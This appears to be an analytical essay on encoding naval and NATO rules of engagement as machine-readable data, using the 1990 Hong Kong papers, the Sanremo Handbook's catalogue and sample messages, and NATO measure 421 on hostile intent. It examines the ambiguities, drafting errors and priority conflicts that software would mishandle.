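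A computer could help with a question like this by replaying past incidents against a proposed profile, but the result would depend on which account it used. In the Secretary for Security's version, the launch gave up because someone pointed a weapon, and screening would not have stopped the tug. In a later account, speedboats that were probably Chinese patrol vessels kept the police launches from reaching the tug. 550C permits screening the launches from those speedboats. The two accounts also disagree about the size of the crew and the number of men in uniform.

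Hatfield called the change to 660 straightforward, but the word "ensure" in its purpose is ambiguous. It could mean following the vessel until it has crossed the boundary, or using the ship to force it across. The second reading would bring riding off back under a different rule. A person who had read the discussion of 550 would see that London did not intend this, but a program given only the text of 660 would have no basis for excluding it.

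It is also unclear which vessels 660 covers. The Secretary for Security explained that Chinese official vessels had a right of innocent passage through Hong Kong waters on their way to and from bases. But the police told a vessel to leave when it tried to exercise jurisdiction there. So whether 660 covers a vessel may depend on what it is doing as well as where it is.

### Inside rule 590

Rule 590 covers the open preparation and firing of weapons. It has seven options, and most of them contain a blank for an activity:

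| Option | Effect |
|---|---|
| A | Prohibits the activity in the presence of hostile or potentially hostile forces |
| B | Permits it in their presence, but not towards them |
| C | Permits it in their presence and in their direction |
| D | Permits it for training or exercises in notified areas, in their presence but not at them |
| E | Permits it under the pretext of training or exercises, in their presence but not at them |
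| F | Permits warning fire ahead or astern of designated units, at a specified distance |
| G | Permits firing weapons or dropping ordnance |

The sender fills the blank in the rule with a number from a list: (1) maintaining radar contact, (2) moving armament, (3) energising fire-control radars, (4) displaying small arms, (5) firing weapons, (6) dropping ordnance, (7) anything else, which the sender must specify. Notes refer to rule 620 for restrictions on decoys and to rule 630 for illuminants.

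Most of this is easy to parse, and only activity 7 needs free text. A validator could require an activity number for options A to E, and a unit and a distance for F. It could also treat the rule as incomplete until someone had loaded 620 and 630.

However, such compact codes make typing errors hard to detect. Hong Kong wanted 590B for activity 4, so that sailors could show their rifles. If a clerk typed 5 instead, the ship could fire its weapons near a Chinese vessel as long as it did not fire towards it. The message would still be valid, because 590B with activity 5 is a permission that somebody might want. The Ministry of Defence's annex spelled out "display of small arms" in words. A message format could require both the number and the words, so that a mismatch could be rejected.

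The letters roughly mark steps of escalation, from a ban at A to opening fire at G. Officials also thought in terms of a scale, and the draft reply objected that some of the commander's proposals would go "slightly too far up the scale at present". But rule 590 can't be encoded as a scale on which each letter includes everything below it, because C permits an activity in the direction of the other side, while D and E again forbid directing it at them. D and E also add a justification for the activity, which in E is false. A sensor on the ship could not tell a real exercise from a pretended one, since the difference lies in what the ship's own commanders intend.

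The scale also applies to each activity separately. With the change, Hong Kong would have had option C for radar contact and option B for small arms. Software that kept only the "highest" letter for rule 590 would treat sailors as permitted to point their rifles at the Chinese crew, which London had refused.

An older proposal for Hong Kong, the FCO's *Annex B to Rules of Engagement* (1980), treats escalation as a procedure. It sets out actions in a table, starting with an unmistakable order to stop, given by loudhailer or signal lamp, for example. One column shows whether each action is compulsory before the next. A program that enforced such a table would have to record which steps the crew had already taken. The 1990 letters set an upper limit without prescribing an order, so a program enforcing them would need as input only what the crew wanted to do now, but it could not check whether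 they had tried something milder first.

### From the papers to a data file

A parser could turn the agreed changes, apart from 660, into something like this:

```
rule  option  applies to                                      change
510   C       automatic weapons                               keep
510   D       pistols, rifles                                 add
590   C       activity 1 (radar contact)                      keep
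590   B       activity 4 (display of small arms)              add
550   A       all harassment                                  ?
550   C       screening police or Hong Kong-registered craft  add
area: 1 mile inside the territorial boundary
```

The last column comes partly from outside the rules. According to a note in the annex, 590B is additional to 590C, and according to Hatfield's minute, 510C stays in force for automatic weapons. For 550, the annex only prints the existing option above the proposed one. If 550C replaces 550A, the express ban on harassment disappears. If both stay in force, they conflict whenever a Chinese crew might see screening as harassment, and the program must treat 550C as the exception. A machine-readable request would have to state whether it adds, replaces or narrows an option.

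The area also comes from Hatfield's minute, which mentions in brackets that the Governor and the commander had agreed on a limit "1 mile inside the territorial boundaries" to avoid disputes over jurisdiction. Given that purpose, the changes must apply everywhere inside the boundary except the outermost mile, where the two sides might disagree about whose waters they were in. A programmer who didn't know the purpose could take the phrase to mean a strip one mile wide along the boundary, and apply the changes only where they were meant not to apply. That strip would also have been useless, because the Chinese vessel in the January incident was about 3 kilometres inside the boundary, and in another case some 20 kilometres.

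In two places the wording of the options differs from what their sponsors wanted. Hatfield meant 550C to protect police launches and the Navy's own fast boats. The text covers police vessels and vessels registered in Hong Kong, which brings in fishing boats but apparently leaves out the Navy's. And Paul understood that sailors could display only non-automatic weapons, whereas 590B refers to "small arms", a term that in rule 510 includes machine guns. A program would apply the text in both cases. That may be the right thing for it to do, but someone should first compare the text with the reasons for it, and can do so only if the reasons are on file. (The reasons need checking as well. Hatfield's minute refers to vessels from "the Republic of China", which is the official name of Taiwan.)

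Hatfield allowed sailors to show their weapons as a deterrent but not to point them as a threat, because the other crew might think the sailors intended to shoot. The ban on pointing did not affect self-defence with the minimum necessary force. The fear of misunderstanding behind the ban is the hardest part to put into a data file.

A later patrol boat might have a remotely controlled gun with its camera fixed to the barrel, so that the operator could look at another vessel only by aiming the gun at it. Software might classify this as observation, which 590B does not mention, and allow it. The other crew would see a gun turn towards them, which is what the officials had wanted to avoid. If the boat's designers had read Hatfield's reason, they would know to fit a separate camera.

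## The Sanremo Handbook: encoding a public catalogue

The Sanremo Handbook gives outsiders a whole catalogue of rules to encode, whereas the Hong Kong papers contain only a handful of rules and the published descriptions of MC 362/1 contain only samples. The Handbook's appendices also follow a fictional naval operation through a request for new measures, the reply, and the order that implements it. This is enough to build a small profile as data and check it by hand. The profile is about a page long and has a surprising number of faults for its length.

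The Sanremo Handbook began at the US Naval War College, where officers from many countries take part in courses and war games. According to Cole and colleagues, these officers often either knew little about ROE or had learned a classified national set that they could not share. Four serving or retired officers, from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States, spent three years writing an unclassified catalogue and testing drafts on international classes. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo, Italy, published the handbook by Cole and colleagues in November 2009. It has since appeared in the six official languages of the United Nations and three others.

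The Sanremo Handbook is a model, separate from NATO's catalogue, and no government has to follow it. Because countries disagree about law and policy, it includes measures that contradict one another, and each country chooses which to use.

In 2022 the Naval War College's journal *International Law Studies* published a *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook*. Its abstract describes much the same purpose as the Sanremo Handbook's, to help users develop ROE for training, exercises, war games and operations. The numbers and wording below come from the 2009 Sanremo Handbook.

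### Groups, series and blanks

The catalogue has 14 groups, each with room for ten series. Group 20–29, for example, covers accomplishing the mission, and series 24 covers disabling fire, which means shooting at a vessel, aircraft or vehicle to stop it manoeuvring without destroying it. A letter identifies each measure in a series. 24A prohibits disabling fire, 24B permits it only to compel compliance with something the planner specifies, and 24C permits it without that limit.

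As in NATO's catalogue, the label does not show whether a measure permits or prohibits. A is a prohibition in most series, but 20A permits non-deadly force. The letters also do not run steadily from strict to permissive. For example, 61B permits harassment that will not cause physical damage, while 61C prohibits harassment that may cause it.

The Sanremo Handbook marks blanks with the word SPECIFY, as NATO's wording does with DESIG, but usually adds a hint about the type of value needed. Measure 50B forbids forces to approach closer than "(SPECIFY distance / range)" to "(SPECIFY area)", so a program can require a length for the first blank and a place for the second. Some blanks have no hint. Measure 54C prohibits aiming weapons in the direction of "(SPECIFY)", which could be a ship, a country or a compass bearing. A parser that searches for SPECIFY will also miss a blank in 100D, where the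 word is missing a letter, and perhaps one in 141B, where it is in lower case. In 91D, one blank contains another. Someone could fix all this by hand in an afternoon, and the catalogue would need it only once.

Unused letters and series numbers are spare. When the catalogue has no suitable measure, planners write their own and give it a spare number from the most appropriate series.

Every profile must include a measure from each of series 10, 11 and 12 (defence of oneself, one's unit and others), 60 (warnings) and 70 (carrying weapons), even if that measure is a prohibition. A mission that goes beyond self-defence also needs a measure from series 20, and an operation in an armed conflict needs measures from series 30 (attacks on military objectives) and 32 (neutrals). Software can therefore flag a profile that omits a required series as an error.

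### Counting means of identification

The easiest measure to encode is probably 31C. It requires forces to identify a target by a number or combination of means that the planner chooses from a list of 13. They include sight, thermal imaging, passive acoustic analysis, and IFF (identification friend or foe, an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically). If the planner asks for any two means, one of which must be IFF, the measure becomes:

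```
measure        31C
effect         require
before         using force against a target
at least       2 means from the list
must include   IFF
```

A weapon system would count the means that have identified the target and compare the total with two. This step involves no judgement about anyone's intentions.

31B has nearly the same list as 31C but omits sight, the first item in 31C, so the letters shift by one. Item c is thermal imaging in 31B and "other means requiring a response" in 31C. Software should therefore store the names of the means, not their letters.

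Counting also assumes that the means are independent. The list separately includes a track's origin and behaviour and its correlation with a flight path. Both could come from the same radar, so one faulty radar could supply two identifications. The text doesn't cover disagreement between means either. If two means identify an aircraft as hostile and a third identifies it as an airliner, the count of hostile identifications is still two.

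### One operation as data

In the invented operation, Restore Stability, a multinational force stops ships at sea to enforce UN Security Council sanctions on a country called Alpha. A second country, Bravo, lets smugglers use its territorial sea, and its warships harass the force. The operation's commander asks the more senior commander of the multinational force for two new measures, 20D and 50F, and the senior commander grants only 20D.

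Each measure can become a record with the same fields. The one for 24B looks like this, where UNSCR means a UN Security Council resolution and XXXX is the Handbook's stand-in for its number:

```
catalogue    Sanremo 2009
number       24B
effect       permit
action       disabling fire
purpose      compel compliance with [blank 1]
blank 1      "UNSCR XXXX"      (type expected: instructions)
status       retained by Commander Operation Restore Stability
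area         Area of Operations
source       ROEIMP Serial One, paragraph 4
```

The catalogue's blank calls for instructions, such as an order to stop, but the message has a resolution there. If a cargo ship carrying nothing illicit ignores an order to stop, it has disobeyed an instruction, but whether it has failed to comply with the resolution depends on what the resolution requires of ships. The same problem affects 23C, on warning shots.

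The whole profile, with the two new requests at the end, comes to ten records:

| Measure | What it permits | Highest force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10C | Individual self-defence | Deadly | In force |
| 11C | Defence of the operation's units | Deadly | In force |
| 12C | Protection of people on boarded vessels | Deadly | In force |
| 20C | Accomplishing the mission | Deadly | In force |
| 23C | Warning shots to compel compliance | Warning shots | In force |
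| 24B | Disabling fire to compel compliance | Disabling fire | Retained by the operation's commander |
| 55H | Ordering suspected ships to divert, and giving them other instructions | None stated | In force |
| 93G | Boarding suspect ships without their agreement | None stated | Retained by the senior commander |
| 20D | Countering force used to interfere with the mission | Deadly | Requested and granted |
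| 50F | Entering Bravo's territorial sea to disrupt smuggling | None stated | Requested and refused |

All ten are permissions, so a program that checked only whether one measure permits what another prohibits would find no conflict and pass the profile.

### Gaps in the profile

A few lines of code can check a profile for the compulsory series. This profile fails because it has measures from series 10, 11, 12 and 20 but none from 60 or 70. Whether it also needs measures from series 30 and 32 depends on whether the operation is part of an armed conflict. The messages don't include that information, so a data file would need a field for it.

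The gap in series 70 would matter a good deal in a machine-readable version. Under the Handbook, silence gives no authority, so on a strict reading nobody in the force may carry a weapon, although several measures permit deadly force. Any sailor would take permission to shoot as permission to carry a gun, but a program would need a separate rule for that inference.

Series 60 causes less trouble. Without it, the force may fire warning shots but has no express authority to give a spoken warning first, unless a warning counts as one of the "other instructions" in 55H. This authority is even less clear because 60A prohibits the use of warnings, while a note to the series states that nothing in the series stops anyone from communicating a warning signal.

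The Sanremo Handbook distinguishes compliant boardings, where the master and crew cooperate, from non-compliant ones, where nobody has obtained their agreement, and opposed ones, where the master or crew has made it clear that they will take steps to prevent the boarding. A note requires a separate measure for each kind, but the profile has only 93G, for non-compliant boardings. So once the senior commander releases 93G, the force may board a ship whose master has not agreed, but not one whose master and crew cooperate or one whose crew has made it clear that they will resist.

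The drafter probably assumed that authority for the harder case included the easier one, and forgot the note. The drafter could also have done this deliberately, since countries disagree about whether a master's consent gives a right to board, but that explanation is weaker because 93D permits compliant boardings on the basis of a Security Council resolution, which this force has.

The boarding party may also have no authority to do anything once it is on board. The Handbook lists 13 series that planners should consider for maritime interdiction, this operation's task, and the profile in force uses four of them. The profile omits series 42, on inspecting and seizing property, so no measure expressly authorises anyone to inspect the holds. The drafter may have thought of inspection as part of boarding. A checker couldn't settle this, but it could list the unused series and ask a planner to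 confirm each omission.

### Faults in the messages

The Handbook's request, authorisation and implementation messages have the same five paragraphs: background, new measures, cancelled measures, measures that remain in force, and remarks. Each message restates the full text of the current measures, so commanders only need to keep the latest one. NATO has separate summary messages for this. Repeating the full text suits software because a ship that has missed three messages is up to date again when it receives the fourth, and a program can compare each message with the one before.

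Such a comparison finds three faults in the samples:

- In the authorising message, paragraph 1 announces that 20C is authorised, while paragraph 2 lists 20D. Both are valid numbers, and 20C was already in force, so looking them up would not raise an alarm. The request and the implementing message both have 20D, which makes paragraph 1 the likely mistake.
- Paragraph 4 is supposed to contain an accurate list of all authorised measures. In the authorising message it omits 20D, which appears only among the new measures in paragraph 2. A program that took paragraph 4 as the complete list would drop the new measure at the moment of its approval.
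- The implementing message has the wrong subject line, "ROEAUTH Serial One", which is also the authorising message's label. Software that sorted messages by subject might discard it as a duplicate, and ships would go on waiting for an order that had already arrived.

These slips are in a teaching document and will not harm anyone, but they remained after a panel from the Institute reviewed the final draft. Staff who write real messages during a crisis have less time and fewer reviewers.

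A more dangerous problem concerns retained measures. In the main text, forces may use a retained measure only when the named commander gives specific approval. The commander can do so by the quickest suitable means and confirm it formally, and the approval may cover one case or a set period, area or mission. The drafting instructions give a different account, in which retained measures stay dormant until someone issues a ROEIMP, the implementing message. ("Dormant" here means only that nobody has released them. It does not imply a triggering contingency, as it does for NATO.)

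Software built on the main text would need a way to record approval that a commander had given by radio, or it would go on blocking the measure. Software built on the drafting instructions could make a worse error if it treated the arrival of a ROEIMP as the release. The sample ROEIMP includes 24B and 93G, each with an amplification that reserves it to a commander, and the software would unlock both. The operation's commander, who sent the message, wouldn't have the authority to unlock 93G, because the senior commander retains that measure.

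A release therefore needs its own record of the measure, the limits of the approval and the person who gave it. The program can then compare that person with the one named in the amplification.

### A spare number and a refusal

50F is blank in the catalogue, so the operation's commander used this spare number for a new measure that would permit entry into Bravo's territorial sea to disrupt smuggling. But 50D already permits entry into a specified area for a specified purpose, and filling its two blanks with Bravo's territorial sea and the disruption of smuggling gives the same measure.

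Using a spare number unnecessarily can cause confusion, because another operation may give 50F an unrelated meaning. It also records the refusal under the wrong number. If another officer later requested 50D with the same two blanks filled in, a program that compared numbers would treat it as a new request, while one that compared the records' fields would match it to the senior commander's earlier refusal.

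The senior commander turned down 50F for the time being because the UN Secretary-General was about to take diplomatic action. The refusal left the profile unchanged, so it added no prohibition. Under the Handbook, ships need no measure to exercise ordinary navigation rights, including innocent passage, which is the right to sail through another country's territorial sea without prejudicing its peace, good order or security. The force's ships may therefore still cross Bravo's waters in innocent passage, as long as they do not go there to disrupt smuggling. A program that encoded the refusal as a forbidden zone on its chart would wrongly block this passage.

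Given the diplomacy, the senior commander might well want the ships to stay out altogether. The obvious measure is 50A, which prohibits entry into a specified area. But a note to series 50 preserves the freedoms of navigation except where a measure in series 58 limits them, and 50A is not in series 58. A program that followed the note literally would let the ships enter, although a person would assume that the express ban takes precedence.

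### Permissions that overlap

Measure 20C permits force, up to and including deadly force, to accomplish the mission. Measure 20D permits the same level of force to counter force used to interfere with the mission. Countering interference looks like part of accomplishing the mission. If the programmer encodes it that way, a comparison tool like Cedar's will report that adding 20D to a profile that already contains 20C permits nothing new.

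The commander may have asked for 20D because they were unsure whether a mission against Alpha's trade covers force against Bravo's warships. That doubt would be sensible, and the Handbook tells commanders to seek clarification when they are unsure of their rules, but the request doesn't mention it as a reason. A report that 20D was redundant would prompt the staff to write the reason down or drop the request.

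The reason they did give fits 20D badly, because they complained of harassment and 20D applies only to force. A warship that keeps cutting across another ship's bow is harassing it but may not be using force against it. Series 61 covers harassment, and 61E permits the force to respond in kind and to a similar extent. As with Pillar Point in Hong Kong, the requested rule does not quite match the events that prompted the request.

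The overlap between 20C and 24B is more serious. Suppose that a smuggler's ship ignores warning shots and runs, and the captain of a patrol ship wants to shoot at its rudder. Under 24B the captain has to wait until the operation's commander releases the measure. But 20C already permits deadly force to accomplish the mission, and according to Cole and colleagues a permission for deadly force includes all lesser degrees of force that the law allows. Disabling fire is normally a lesser degree. (If it is likely to kill someone it is deadly force, and 20C covers it anyway.) In the notation of the U-turn example:

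```
20C:  Mission               ⇒P  DisablingFire
24B:  Mission, Released     ⇒P  DisablingFire
```

If one permission is enough, the first line always supplies it, and the condition in the second never matters. The captain may fire. Yet nobody would bother to retain a measure that had no effect, so a human reader infers a further rule and a ranking:

```
R:    Mission, ¬Released    ⇒O  ¬DisablingFire
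R > 20C
```

The Handbook contains neither line. It has something like them for boarding, where a note requires a separate measure for each kind of boarding, so a general permission cannot replace 93G, but Series 24 has no such note. A captain who did not want to wait could even cite the Handbook's remark that the tactical employment of approved ROE is a matter of command judgement.

R also has a gap, because it blocks disabling fire but not heavier force. The captain may not shoot at the rudder but may still sink the ship under 20C, if the law allows it. To prevent that, R has to cover disabling fire and anything more severe against a vessel that will not comply. That would greatly narrow 20C, and only the authorities who approved the profile can say whether they intended that.

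### The multinational matrix

To show planners which nation's ships can do what, the Handbook provides a matrix, with the nations across the top and the measures down the side. The sample covers four imaginary nations, A to D. "YES" means that a nation's units have a measure available, "NO" means that they don't, and a footnote marks any limit. Some of the numbers don't match the catalogue:

| Number in matrix | Label in matrix | Catalogue text for that number | Measure that fits the label |
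|---|---|---|---|
| 11A | Unit self-defence of other nations' units | Permits unit self-defence, with listed exceptions | 11C |
| 23A | Warning shots | Prohibits warning shots | 23D |
| 24C | Disabling fire | Permits disabling fire | 24C |
| 93H | Opposed boarding | Permits opposed boarding of specified ships | 93H |

The mistake in 23A reverses the meaning. Nations A, B and D have a "YES" in that row and C has a "NO". Someone reading the label would understand that A, B and D can fire warning shots, though A needs permission from higher authority. A program that looked up the number would treat warning shots as banned for those three nations but not for C. If it also had a permissive default, it would select C to fire them, even though C is the only nation whose ships cannot.

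The numbers may be left over from an earlier draft of the catalogue. A program could catch this fault by looking up each number and flagging any prohibition that the matrix presents as a capability. The mismatch in 11A is harder to catch, because the label and the text both concern unit self-defence and differ only in whose units they cover.

A lookup would miss the problem with 93H. Nation D may carry out opposed boardings, but a footnote limits this to cases with a "low threat of resistance". The Handbook defines an opposed boarding as one where the master or crew has already made it clear that they will try to prevent it. Perhaps the footnote allows for passive resistance, such as pulling up the ladder, but somebody would have to ask nation D.

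### Five kinds of silence

So far the checks have mostly relied on the Handbook's restrictive general default, but there are others:

| If the profile does not mention | Then |
|---|---|
| Most actions | Forces have no authority for them |
| Individual or unit self-defence | The right applies without limits from the ROE |
| Freedoms of navigation and overflight | Forces may exercise them |
| Direct fire, or indirect fire with an observer | Forces may use it |
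| Indirect fire without an observer | Forces may not use it |

Direct fire is aimed at a target the shooter can see, while indirect fire, such as most artillery fire, is aimed at a target out of sight. The starting position here is the ban on unobserved artillery fire, which Boddens Hosang gave as an example of policy going beyond the law.

The default on direct fire must mean that direct fire is an acceptable way to apply force when another measure or self-defence justifies it. A programmer who read the default alone could easily take it as permission to shoot at anything forces can see. The defaults cover both whether forces may use force and by what method, and a program has to check them in that order.

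By default, the right of self-defence is unlimited. According to the Handbook, a measure limits it only if it "specifically" does so. For countries that let commanders limit individual self-defence, the catalogue offers 10B, which permits non-deadly force in self-defence. A drafter who chooses 10B presumably wants to rule out deadly force, but adding a permission to an unlimited right changes nothing. 10A specifically limits the right because it permits force with listed exceptions, whereas 10B does so only if the reader assumes that permitting non-deadly force excludes deadly force.

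Each series 10 measure needs its own flag to show whether it limits the default right of self-defence or adds to it, and a lawyer would have to set the flags. A single rule that any series 10 measure replaces the default would work for 10B but not for 10D, which permits non-deadly force to defend property when damage to it is likely to lead to injuries. Under that rule, a profile with 10D as its only series 10 measure would let sailors defend a fuel tank but not themselves.

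Permissions can also depend on one another. In an armed conflict, 30A permits attacks on declared hostile forces and other military objectives in a specified area. But in the guidance on targeting, Cole and colleagues state that no attack is possible without a series 20 measure permitting the use of force. A program that accepts any single permission as sufficient would therefore also make a mistake here, by allowing an attack under 30A alone.

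### An order of priority

Cedar's rule, "forbid always wins", would not help with Restore Stability, because the profile contains no prohibitions. "The more specific measure wins" works better, since it puts the retained 24B ahead of the general 20C, as a human reader would. But if the smuggler's ship turned and tried to ram the patrol ship, disabling fire might be the mildest way to stop it. 24B still mentions disabling fire specifically, so a program that ranked measures by the action they mention would make the captain wait for the operation's commander to answer before firing.

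The sample profile guards against this with a paragraph, placed above the list of measures, that preserves individual and unit self-defence whatever the ROE contain. A parser that extracted only the numbered lines would lose that paragraph. The later messages list 10C and 11C but do not repeat the paragraph, even though commanders are supposed to be able to rely on those messages alone. The catalogue also addresses the point directly for warning shots, since series 23 applies only outside self-defence, but series 24 has no such wording.

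An order that handles both the fleeing ship and the ramming one would have four levels, with the strongest first:

1. Express limits on self-defence, in countries that allow them.
2. Self-defence.
3. Conditions on retained measures that nobody has released.
4. General permissions to use force for the mission.

Under this ranking, the captain must wait for approval before stopping the smuggler from escaping, but not before preventing a collision. The ranking would not resolve the clash between 50A and the freedoms of navigation, which needs a separate ranking. Each country would also have to decide whether the first level exists for its forces. Software could not work out the ranking from the catalogue, because other rankings fit the text just as well, including one in which 20C prevails and the retention of 24B is only a formality.

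Software could list every pair of measures that conflict over the same action and are not ranked. For Restore Stability, the list would include 20C and 24B, and the staff could ask the senior commander which one prevails when they request 20D. Otherwise, the captain of a patrol ship may be the first to notice the conflict, when the smuggler is already heading for Bravo's waters.

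## Measure 421: a permission whose meaning lies in annexes

Measure 421 in NATO's catalogue authorises attack on any forces or targets that show hostile intent against NATO forces, "not constituting an imminent attack". The *Legal Deskbook* version has no blanks to fill in, so it looks easier to turn into data than most of the Sanremo profile, but its two key terms depend on other sources. MC 362/1 defines "hostile intent". What counts as an imminent attack depends on national law, and nations disagree about it.

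### Hostile acts and hostile intent

MC 362/1 defines a hostile act as an intentional act that causes serious prejudice or poses a serious danger to NATO-led or other designated forces. Its examples include laying mines that restrict NATO forces, flying a military aircraft into NATO airspace and ignoring the interceptors' instructions, deliberately impeding NATO operations, and breaching a secure area.

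Hostile intent is a likely and identifiable threat. Forces must recognise it from both the capability and preparedness to inflict damage, and evidence of an intention to do so. Possible examples are manoeuvring into a position to launch weapons, deploying remote means of targeting, and using "tattletales", small vessels that sail ahead of a fleet to identify other ships.

An act can match an example without being a hostile act, so whoever judges it must also consider the state of the crisis, the political situation and, if known, what the other side intends. A military aircraft that enters NATO airspace and ignores the interceptors fits one example exactly, but its pilot may be defecting. Cole and colleagues state that no checklist of indicators is conclusive for hostile intent. Their list includes aiming weapons, closing to within range and passing on targeting information, all of which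 may show hostile intent, depending on the circumstances.

The two sources also classify the same conduct differently. Laying mines is a hostile act in MC 362/1, but in the Sanremo Handbook laying naval mines, or preparing to, is a sign of hostile intent. NATO covers hostile acts in measure 422 and hostile intent in measure 421. If a profile contained only 422, a program using NATO's list would treat an attack on a minelayer as authorized, but one using the Handbook's list would not.

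People can misuse a checklist too. *When Looks Could Kill* (Gaston, 2017), a study of self-defence and hostile intent in Afghanistan, reproduces cockpit talk from before an air strike in February 2010. The crew, watching two vehicles that belonged to civilians, concluded that "tactical movement" and intercepted radio chatter together amounted to hostile intent.

### Where self-defence stops

Soldiers may already respond to an imminent attack in self-defence, so 421 is for threats that have not got that far. For any nation N:

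```
self-defence in N  =  response to what N counts as an actual or imminent attack
added by 421 in N  =  hostile intent, minus what N counts as an imminent attack
```

Gaston drew on more than 75 interviews with soldiers, military lawyers and observers to compare American, British, French and German practice. For the United States, a hostile act or hostile intent triggers self-defence, and "imminent" does not have to mean immediate. The three European countries base a soldier's self-defence on domestic criminal law and take "imminent" to mean immediate. So 421 adds little or nothing to an American unit's authority, while a French unit beside it may have no other authority to act against a threat that is real but not immediate.

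On paper, the two lines add up to the same total for both units while 421 is in force. The difference appears when a headquarters withdraws or restricts the measure. From 2009, ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, issued directives that limited several kinds of force to reduce civilian casualties. These directives could restrict the Europeans' use of 421 and 422 but not anyone's self-defence, so American troops kept more of their freedom to fire on ambiguous threats. A program that compared only the measures available to each contingent would have shown the same restriction for all.

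The Sanremo Handbook's definition would cause a different error. It defines hostile intent as the threat of an *imminent* use of force, which suits the handbook's treatment of hostile intent as a ground for self-defence. Cole and colleagues acknowledge that some nations connect the term with the mission instead. If a programmer used the handbook's definition for 421, the measure would authorise attack only on people who threatened imminent force without threatening an imminent attack. Hardly anyone fits that description, so the measure would remain in the profile but have almost no effect.

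Some threats may also fall under neither self-defence nor 421. French law requires soldiers acting in self-defence to be able to identify their attacker. According to a French military lawyer whom Gaston cites, troops in Kosovo facing a violent and partly armed mob could not respond in self-defence because they could not pick out one attacker. If such a mob is about to attack, the words "not constituting an imminent attack" exclude it from 421 as well. A human reader would probably assume that authority to deal with a more distant threat includes a nearer one, but a program that encoded those words as a condition would return no authority to respond.

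The published definition also sets no limit on how distant the threat may be. A senior German commander thought hostile intent could justify an air strike on a known bomb-maker working far away if nothing else could stop him. He would not have extended it to someone who could pose no threat within the next few hours or even days, but he thought the Americans would go further.

### The 42 series in Afghanistan

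Few public records show 421 in use by number. The best is a British training presentation for platoon commanders, part of which Gaston reproduces. It lists 421, 422 and 429A, the last of which covers attacks on positively identified enemy forces. From 1 May 2009, 421 and 422 were "standing" for British land and aviation units in the operation, so the units no longer had to apply to a headquarters before using them. They still needed authority for 429A, either in advance or during an operation.

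The presentation contains errors that a parser would have to handle. It prints 429A once as 492A. It also describes 422 first as covering hostile acts that are not an *actual* attack, and later as covering hostile acts that are not an *imminent* attack. Only the first description covers a man who is breaching a camp's perimeter and is about to shoot. A soldier could shoot him in self-defence anyway, but two programs, each using a different description, would log different grounds for the shooting.

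British troops had much more freedom at some times than at others, and the wording of 421 would not have shown a soldier which arrangement applied. In July 2007, after heavy civilian casualties in Helmand province, Britain put its forces on Card Alpha, its rules for peacekeeping, which in effect limited them to self-defence unless they obtained special authority. A military lawyer who was there in 2008 recalled that permission to act on hostile intent typically took days of observation and a lot of paperwork. Headquarters rarely gave it, and many units stopped asking. The standing authority of May 2009 was a brief exception.

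Germany, by contrast, officially maintained until mid-2009 that it was not taking part in an armed conflict, and its soldiers could use force only in self-defence. New rules that summer let them respond to hostile intent. France accepted nearly all the common NATO rules from the start, but until 2005 a soldier who fired under the hostile-intent rules risked prosecution at home, where the law offered no clear excuse beyond self-defence. Parliament then changed the Defence Code. Even so, French commanders remained "very prudent" about using the 42 series, according to a military lawyer.

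Gaston put the same situations to soldiers from each country and asked whether they could fire:

| Situation | American | French | German, after the 2009 change | British, with 421 and 422 available | British, self-defence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man fires, then drops his weapon | Yes | No, unless he seems to be moving to attack again | About half said yes | Perhaps, with restraint if he is unarmed | No |
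| A man seems to be burying a bomb | Yes, if they perceive an imminent threat | Only with specific authority | In theory, if certain | Yes, if certain | No |
| A man seems to be reporting troop positions by phone | Yes, if they perceive an imminent threat | Only with specific authority | No | Yes, if the information suggests a threat | No |

These are tendencies among people who mostly joined the study through acquaintances, and some answers depended on what the soldier had been taught in a particular year. Even so, the two British columns differ more from each other than either does from some of the foreign ones. The German answers also show that having Measure 421 did not bring a nation's practice into line with its allies'.

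People can also be tempted to label force as self-defence or as something else according to which is more convenient. On the night of 3–4 September 2009, Colonel Georg Klein, the German commander at Kunduz, ordered an air strike on two hijacked fuel tankers stuck in mud. The strike killed an estimated 100 to 150 people, most of them civilians. Klein had declared "troops in contact", which in effect claims self-defence. A senior commander who served there soon afterwards told Gaston that this was the only way Klein could get the strike under the restrictions then in force. According to a press report in the papers of the Bundestag inquiry, the pilots asked whether there was an imminent threat and offered to fly low over the tankers first, but Klein declined the offer.

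Software that released a weapon only when someone had set "imminent" to true would not have prevented the strike and would have recorded it as self-defence.

### The ROE annex

The *Legal Deskbook* recommends that the main text of an operation's ROE annex explain the mandate, the applicable law, self-defence, the key definitions and any national differences, and it lists six appendices that normally follow. Most of them could affect what a unit does under 421:

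| Appendix | Contents | Possible effect on 421 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hostile act and hostile intent | Indicators for this mission | Which conduct counts |
| 2. Mission ROE | Purpose of the rules, whom they apply to and when | Who may use the measure |
| 3. Land operations | Searches, crowd control, detention | Whether soldiers can detain a suspect instead |
| 4. Air operations | Criteria for releasing weapons, interception | What a crew must establish first |
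| 5. Maritime operations | Boarding, warning shots, disabling fire | Which milder steps are open to a ship |
| 6. Open publication | What the public may know | None |

The *Legal Deskbook* describes the indicators in Appendix 1 as conduct that could justify force in *self-defence*, but 421 applies to hostile intent that falls short of an imminent attack. The same list would therefore apply to two thresholds, and a programmer would have to ask the drafters whether each indicator points to an imminent attack, a more distant threat, or either.

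Even the phrase "NATO forces" in 421 may need a definition. The annex can specify whether "forces" includes civilians who work as integral members of a contingent. If a gunman is tracking only a civilian interpreter, whether 421 applies depends on that definition.

Notices of national variance may be incomplete. The Bundeswehr's *Bomb Drop am 4. September 2009 im Raum Kunduz/AFG* (2009), a letter from the legal adviser of the German operations command to a prosecutor in Dresden, explains the rules in force at the time of the Kunduz strike. German soldiers applying ISAF's rules had to observe the limits in the Bundestag's mandate, but Germany had no reservations on file with NATO. A program that loaded only declared reservations would not have applied those limits.

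The letter also mentions a pocket card for German soldiers, reissued on 24 July 2009. The *Legal Deskbook* requires that the most junior soldier be able to understand such cards and that the simpler wording not change the policy. Whenever the rules change, someone has to replace the printed cards and retrain the soldiers who carry them.

According to the German broadcaster DW, the revised card allowed soldiers to act against people who were planning, preparing or supporting attacks, or who showed other hostile behaviour. That wording is reasonable for soldiers who have had the training, but as a definition of hostile intent it omits capability, which is half of NATO's test. "Supporting" would also be hard to apply without guidance, since a farmer who gives fighters a meal supports them in some sense.

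### Policy indicators

The *Legal Deskbook* states that "Political Policy Indicators" in the ROE help commanders judge whether to use the force that the Council has authorised. It neither defines the term nor gives an example, and NATO does not appear to have published a definition. The context suggests that an indicator guides how readily a commander should use existing authority, without granting any new authority.

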